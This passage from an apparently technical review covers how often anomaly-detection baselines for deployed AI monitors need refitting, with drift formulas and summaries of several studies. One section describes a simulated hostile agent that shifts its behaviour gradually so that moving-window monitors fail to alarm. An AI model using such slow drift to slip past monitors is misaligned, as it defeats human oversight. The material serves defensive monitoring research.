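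Keeping the old data may work even better. Chae and colleagues trained a single detector on real images of all 15 products in one collection, and it reached an AUROC of 98.9 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent for 15 separate detectors of the same design. But the products differ from one another much more clearly than spring and summer do, and each product's normal appearance stayed the same during the test. Choosing the right baseline would probably be harder when monitoring a camera feed or a language model.

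Choosing a baseline by resemblance also fails when an event is unusual because of its timing. Office work at 3 a.m. on a Sunday looks like weekday activity, so a rule based on resemblance would compare it with the weekday baseline and treat it as normal. A rule based on the calendar would compare it with activity at the same hour on other Sundays.

Yang and Radke (2024), in *Context-aware Video Anomaly Detection in Long-Term Datasets*, gave a detector this kind of information. They collected 2,000 one-minute videos of a baseball stadium over three months, along with the hour, the day of the week and the game schedule. Their detector, Trinity, learns which appearance and movement go with which circumstances, and its anomaly score rises when the two do not match, so a crowd at the gates is normal before a game but anomalous on a day without one.

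To test this, Yang and Radke ran each of 20 ordinary videos twice, once with the correct circumstances and once with false ones. Trinity's AUROC was 92.0 per cent. Detectors that ignore the circumstances must score 50 per cent on this test, because they receive the same video both times. Trinity's advantage was smaller on real anomalies, many of which would be unusual at any time. It scored 75.5 per cent, and MNAD, the best of the other detectors, scored 72.3 per cent.

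Yang and Radke object to keeping a separate model for each condition because time is continuous and games start at different hours, so any boundary between conditions is somewhat arbitrary. Separate baselines also divide the data. By Berlin's rule, separate 1 per cent thresholds for weekdays and weekends would need 12,800 harmless cases in total, while a separate threshold for each hour of the week would need more than a million. A detector that takes the time as an input can apply what it learns from one hour to similar hours.

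If the length of the cycle is known, it is simpler to let the normal range vary over the cycle. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) did this for vibrations in machinery, where every turn of a compressor produces a harmless jolt. Their method, PeriodicCALM, first finds readings that are unusual overall. It then compares each one with the normal range for that point in the cycle, averaged over the training cycles, and raises an alarm only if it falls outside that range too.

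In the most extreme simulated case, the share of alarms that were genuine rose from 9.4 to 97.4 per cent. On the simulated compressor data, the extra check removed the false alarms in typical runs without losing genuine ones, but it made much less difference on data with a weaker cycle. An operator can therefore compare false-alarm rates at different points in the cycle before deciding whether a cyclic baseline is worth the effort.

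A cyclic baseline still goes stale if the cycle itself changes. Witulska and colleagues suggest that anomaly decisions then be suspended until the detector has retrained on the new normal conditions. That may be acceptable for a compressor, but it would leave an AI model unmonitored just when its behaviour or its users had changed. Keeping the old baseline in use during retraining would avoid that gap but cause more false alarms.

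The researchers also recommend training on at least three complete cycles. A monitor of an AI model would then need three weeks of data to learn the weekly pattern and three years to learn the yearly one, but few companies run the same model for that long. An operator could carry a yearly pattern from one model to the next by storing the conversations and running them through each new version, as long as people still use the model in much the same way.

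## How often a baseline needs re-fitting

The refitting interval is the time from one fit until an error rate leaves the range the operator accepts. It depends on how far the scores can drift before that happens, which the operator's targets determine, and on how fast they drift. No published study appears to have measured the drift rate for a one-class baseline on a deployed AI model, so the rates in the examples below are illustrative.

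### Steady drift

Suppose again that harmless scores follow a bell curve. If the target false-positive rate is p and the operator will accept a rate of up to q, the average harmless score can rise by

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − q)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x below it. For a target of 1 per cent and a limit of 2 per cent, d is 2.326 − 2.054, or 0.27. If the scores rise steadily by r standard deviations a week, the interval is

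T = d / r

which here is 0.27/r weeks. The table gives the interval for three targets, with a doubling as the limit each time.

| Target and limit | Allowed rise (d) | Interval at r = 0.02 | Interval at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, rising to 10% | 0.36 | 18 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| 1%, rising to 2% | 0.27 | 14 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 0.1%, rising to 0.2% | 0.21 | 11 weeks | 2.1 weeks |

A stricter false-alarm target shortens the interval between re-fits, but much less than faster drift does. A wider spread of scores also shortens it. With a 1 per cent target, a 13 per cent wider spread doubles the false alarms even if the average does not change.

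The accepted range should have a lower end too, because the monitor misses more bad cases when scores fall. A fall of 0.25 standard deviations halves a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but it also cuts detection from 75 to 66 per cent in the earlier example, where bad cases score 3 standard deviations above harmless ones.

The formula assumes that each week's change adds to the last. If the average instead moved about 0.02 standard deviations in a random direction each week, the false-positive rate would take more than three years, on average, to double or halve. To estimate the interval, an operator therefore needs to check whether the weekly changes go in the same direction, as well as how large they are.

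On jailbreak attacks from 2023, the false-negative rate of Piet and colleagues' labelled detector rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent in about nine months. If the jailbreaks' scores follow a bell curve, they fell by 1.3 standard deviations over that period, or about 0.035 a week. At that speed, a false-negative rate of 1 per cent would double in about eight weeks. Many of the jailbreaks' dates were simulated, so this estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

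Model updates can move scores just as far in one step. The worst update in Shire and Kim's study raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1 to 15 per cent. If the spread of scores stayed the same, that is also a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. A re-fitting schedule based on gradual drift would not have allowed for this jump.

### A yearly cycle

When scores vary with the seasons, the re-fitting interval depends on when the baseline was fitted. Suppose, again for illustration, that the average harmless score rises and falls over 52 weeks, reaching one standard deviation above and below its midpoint.

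A baseline fitted at the midpoint, while scores are rising, reaches its limit when

sin(2πt / 52) = 0.27

which happens after about 2.3 weeks. Scores change fastest at that point, by 0.12 standard deviations a week. A baseline fitted at the trough reaches the limit when

1 − cos(2πt / 52) = 0.27

or after about 6.3 weeks, because scores change slowly at first.

A baseline fitted at the peak never exceeds its target false-alarm rate, because scores can only fall from there. But after six weeks the false-alarm rate has halved. After six months scores are two standard deviations lower, and the detection rate in the running example is 9 per cent.

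Refitting whenever the false-positive rate doubled or halved would take about 15 refits every year. Including the seasonal cycle in the baseline avoids most of them. If the swing from trough to peak is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, the cycle alone never requires a refit.

The Aalborg study's drift date of 5 March can't replace the assumed amplitude, because the weather was among the inputs to that test.

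### Too few cases to refit sooner

Frequent refitting leaves less time to collect new cases. Berlin's rule for sample sizes implies that a threshold based on few cases is imprecise, with a typical error of half the rule's margin. For a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the typical error is about 31 per cent of that rate with 1,000 cases and 10 per cent of it with 10,000. The error is larger with 1,000 cases because they yield only about 10 flags.

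Near a 1 per cent threshold, the 31 per cent error in the rate from 1,000 cases is equivalent to moving the threshold by about 0.12 standard deviations, or six weeks of drift at 0.02 standard deviations a week. The 10 per cent error from 10,000 cases is equivalent to about 0.04 standard deviations, or two weeks of drift. An operator who resets the threshold every month on 1,000 new cases would therefore typically introduce a larger error than the reset removes.

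Keeping some older cases reduces the sampling error, but the threshold then lags behind the current scores. Suppose the operator vets m harmless cases a week and uses those from the last W weeks. The average case is W/2 weeks old, so the threshold lags by rW/2. The expected squared error of a 1 per cent threshold, in standard deviations, is about

(rW / 2)² + 14 / (mW)

and it is smallest when

W = (28 / (mr²))^(1/3)

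With 1,000 vetted cases a week and a drift of 0.02, the best window is about four weeks. With 100 cases a week, it is about nine weeks. The operator can still recalculate the threshold every week, because a moving window reuses most of its cases.

If the scores follow a bell curve, calculating the threshold from their mean and spread gives the same precision with about a quarter as many cases. Fitting a whole baseline usually needs more data than setting a threshold. A reference set that covers less than a week also misses some days of the week, however many cases it contains.

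### Calendar, event or signal

An operator can refit a baseline on fixed dates, after known events, or when a check detects a problem. Fixed dates suit slow drift at a known speed. They work badly for sudden changes, because a change at a random moment goes uncorrected for half the interval on average, or seven weeks on a 14-week schedule.

Refitting after known events avoids the wait, because a company can have a new threshold ready on the day it releases a model or tool. Unannounced changes and gradual shifts in use need one of the other approaches.

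Most experience with these choices comes from monitoring computer systems. *Anomaly Detection in a Large-scale Cloud Platform* (Islam, Pourmajidi and colleagues, 2020) describes an IBM Cloud monitoring system that used predefined limits. It missed some real problems and produced so many false alerts that staff could not rely on them. No single limit suited every component. For example, a response time of 300 milliseconds might be too slow for one kind of request but acceptable for a database query.

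IBM's replacement used neural networks and could detect anomalies up to 20 minutes earlier. Islam and colleagues argue that a model trained once is unsuitable for data that arrive continuously, and they favour updating it from the stream. But the new system also used a different kind of detector, so we can't tell how much the updating contributed to its success.

*Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compared re-fitting on a fixed schedule with re-fitting when a change in the data is detected. The study used 67 hourly records of Yahoo's internet traffic, each lasting one to two months, and 17 records of Amazon server activity, taken every five minutes for 5 to 17 days. The detectors were trained on the first half of each record and tested on the second.

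The researchers trained their main detector, an autoencoder for time series, on data from which they had removed the known anomalies. Its threshold was the largest reconstruction error on the training data. They retrained it either on a schedule, weekly for the Yahoo data and daily for the Amazon data, or only when a drift detector found a change. The drift detector checked statistical features of each series, such as its variance and how strongly each value depended on earlier ones.

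The table gives the results when each retraining replaced old data with new. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the detection rate. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are.

| Data | Retraining | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Never | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| | When drift was detected | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| | Every week | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
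| Amazon | Never | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| | When drift was detected | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| | Every day | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Scheduled retraining gave the best F1 on both datasets, though it only slightly outperformed triggered retraining on the Amazon data. Triggered retraining had similar precision but found fewer anomalies. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that the drift detector missed some harmful changes. The detector also measured changes in the data rather than in the model's errors.

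The autoencoder improved less when it was retrained on all the old data plus the new. Its F1 with scheduled retraining was then 0.42 on the Yahoo data and 0.34 on the Amazon data. But retraining only on recent weeks lowered the F1 of another detector, which looks for unusual patterns in a series' frequencies, from 0.25 to 0.19 on the Yahoo data, perhaps because it needs a longer record.

These results support retraining a one-class baseline regularly, but they don't show how often. The researchers tried only one schedule on each dataset and tested it for at most five weeks or nine days, depending on the dataset. They also assumed that someone had labelled the anomalies in the training data. Without labels, an operator would risk training the detector to treat last week's anomalies as normal, much as a jailbreak detector retrained weekly on its own labels can repeat its earlier mistakes. On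 the Yahoo data, even the best version raised more false alarms than genuine ones.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that uses more specific signals to decide when to update. It updates a toxic-comment classifier, trained on labelled data, when any of seven measures passes its limit. One measure tracks change in the text as a whole. The others track attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its estimates of toxicity and the toxic comments it misses. The researchers found that the safety measures caught changes that the general measure did not.

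The update then focuses on difficult cases. Of the new training examples, 35 per cent are toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss and 25 per cent are harmless ones it is likely to flag. The rest are comments it is likely to miss that concern identity groups, and comments it classifies with low confidence. Updating raised the share of toxic comments detected from 84.5 to 87.8 per cent on later comments from the same collection, and from 71.1 to 85.2 per cent on a collection from another source.

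Xin and colleagues compared this with no update and with an update on a random, balanced sample. Neither comparison shows whether the triggers would beat a fixed schedule. Using seven measures also increases the chance of an unnecessary update. If each measure had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false signal, about 7 per cent of checks would produce at least one. The measure of missed toxic comments also needs labels, which in live use may arrive late or not at all.

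### How long a signal takes

A check for staleness takes time to gather evidence, and the detector stays stale in the meantime. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), a position paper without measurements, describes the choice of alarm limit as a trade-off between false alarms and delay.

To see the size of this trade-off, suppose the operator runs 1,000 new harmless cases through the detector each week and refits the baseline if the detector flags too many.

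| Refit when the detector flags at least | False signals while the rate is 1% | Average wait after it rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 1,000 | One or two a year | 1.3 checks |
| 20 of 1,000 | One every five or six years | 1.9 checks |

Checking this way is quick, but it needs 52,000 vetted cases a year. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a method for operators with far fewer labels. At each step, the method receives one case labelled by a person and 15 unlabelled cases. A second model labels those 15, and the method uses the human labels to correct for that model's systematic mistakes. It raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that the average error since monitoring began has passed a set limit.

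In one test, the researchers gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, or about step 530 with the human labels alone. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the limit at step 600 and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800.

The delay in the language test was therefore about 220 steps, or about three weeks if people labelled ten cases a day. The alarm came sooner with a better second model, at step 450 with the strongest one tested and step 509 with the weakest. The default settings allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

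Because the method averages over the whole period since monitoring began, it also detects a change more slowly the longer the model has worked well. If the error jumped at step 200 and then stayed constant, the average took another 80 steps to reach the limit. After the same jump at step 2,000, it would take another 800. An operator who uses this method should therefore start a new average after each refit.

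Zhang and colleagues monitored the deployed model's errors. The same method could monitor an anomaly detector by counting each flagged harmless case as an error. But a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate flags only about one in a hundred harmless cases, so with one label per step the delay could be much longer.

Refitting is only one possible response to an alarm. Xie also lists human review, an audit, a fallback system and switching off the affected feature. After an abrupt change, the old error guarantees may have to be suspended until someone rebuilds them under the new conditions.

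### How refitting can hide a slow attack

Attackers, like sampling error, are a reason not to refit too often. Helm and colleagues added a hostile agent to their simulated group of five. It behaved normally until step 400, then began answering some questions with a fixed phrase, eventually doing so three-quarters of the time.

When the agent made this change over 10 steps, a control chart based on the previous 200 steps raised several alarms in a row. When the agent took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the group's behaviour, and most values stayed inside them. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack, but after the slow one it declined gradually and settled at a lower level. In 100 repetitions of each kind of attack, with a simple stand-in for the language model, slower attacks set off fewer alarms at every sensitivity tested.

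A baseline computed over a moving window can miss a steady rise. Once a value has risen in a straight line for the length of the window, the window's mean and standard deviation have grown with it, and the newest value is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, however steep the line. Random variation can still set off an alarm, but the rise alone never reaches a limit of two or three standard deviations. A steep rise is therefore detectable mainly at the start, before it fills the window.

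Weekly or monthly refitting has the same weakness if the operator compares each new baseline only with the one before it, because an attacker can keep each change small enough to pass. An operator who refits often therefore has a greater need for an old, vetted baseline for comparison.

### Official guidance and current practice

Official guidance does not yet give an interval for re-fitting a baseline. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the state of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, industry and research.

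Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often to monitor and whether to base monitoring on the calendar or on events. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another asked how to detect when a model becomes stale. Rao and colleagues also identify the lack of established baselines and thresholds as a gap, and the difficulty of detecting drift as a barrier. The report does not recommend solutions. Its participants mostly discussed the performance of AI systems in general, but anyone maintaining an anomaly detector faces the same questions.

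*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers, tool websites and other sources. It found that scheduled monitoring is more common for traditional machine learning and real-time monitoring is more common for generative AI, though some systems combine the two. "Scheduled" and "real-time" describe how often a monitor examines new data, not how often anyone refits its baseline. For example, a monitor can score every conversation within a second and still compare it with a reference set from last year.

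Software usually runs the tests and sends the alerts, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, and choosing baselines and thresholds is often only partly automated. Automatic retraining is less common than alerting, and more common in traditional systems than in generative AI.

There is little evidence that the available methods work in practice. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production. Naveed and colleagues also list separating real drift from seasonal variation and noise as an open problem, although 18 sources offer ways to measure drift. An operator who buys a monitoring tool will therefore probably have to measure how often the baseline needs refitting on their own system.

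### A rule for each kind of change

A pilot can give a first estimate of the re-fitting interval. The operator freezes a baseline, measures the scores it gives harmless inputs every week for two or three months, and divides the allowed rise in those scores by the observed weekly rise. Re-fitting at about half that interval leaves room for sampling error and for faster drift later. A pilot this short cannot reveal a yearly cycle, so the regular checks have to continue.

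The table gives a rule for each kind of change. "Measurement" means an experiment tested the rule or its main step, and "inference" means the rule follows from arithmetic or from evidence about other systems.

| Kind of change | When to check | What to refit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to the monitored model | Before release, using stored harmless prompts and known bad ones | The threshold every time, and the detector if it ranks cases less well | Measurement for labelled probes; inference for one-class baselines |
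| Unannounced change by a provider | At regular short intervals, by testing the model from outside | The same as for an announced update | Measurement for detecting the change; inference for refitting |
| Slow drift in harmless use | Weekly or monthly, on fresh vetted cases | The threshold or baseline, at about half the estimated interval | Inference, with some support from measurements on server monitors |
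| Daily or weekly cycle | Once, by comparing false alarms across hours and days | The baseline, using several full cycles or the time as an input | Measurement on machinery and stadium video; inference for AI models |
| Yearly cycle | Monthly, watching for low alarm rates as well as high ones | The baseline, keeping data from earlier seasons | Measurement of rising camera errors; inference for the rule |
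| New language, tool or harmless activity | Before launch, or when it first appears | The baseline, adding vetted examples and keeping the old ones | Measurement in one test with translated conversations; inference elsewhere |
| New kinds of attack | At least monthly, on recent attacks | The labelled detector, using labels from people | Measurement on jailbreaks from 2023, with partly simulated dates |
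| New definition of harm | On the day the rules change | The labels first, then the detector and threshold | Inference |
| Slow manipulation of the baseline | At every refit, against an old vetted baseline | Nothing until people have reviewed the differences | Measurement of the weakness in simulation; inference for the remedy |
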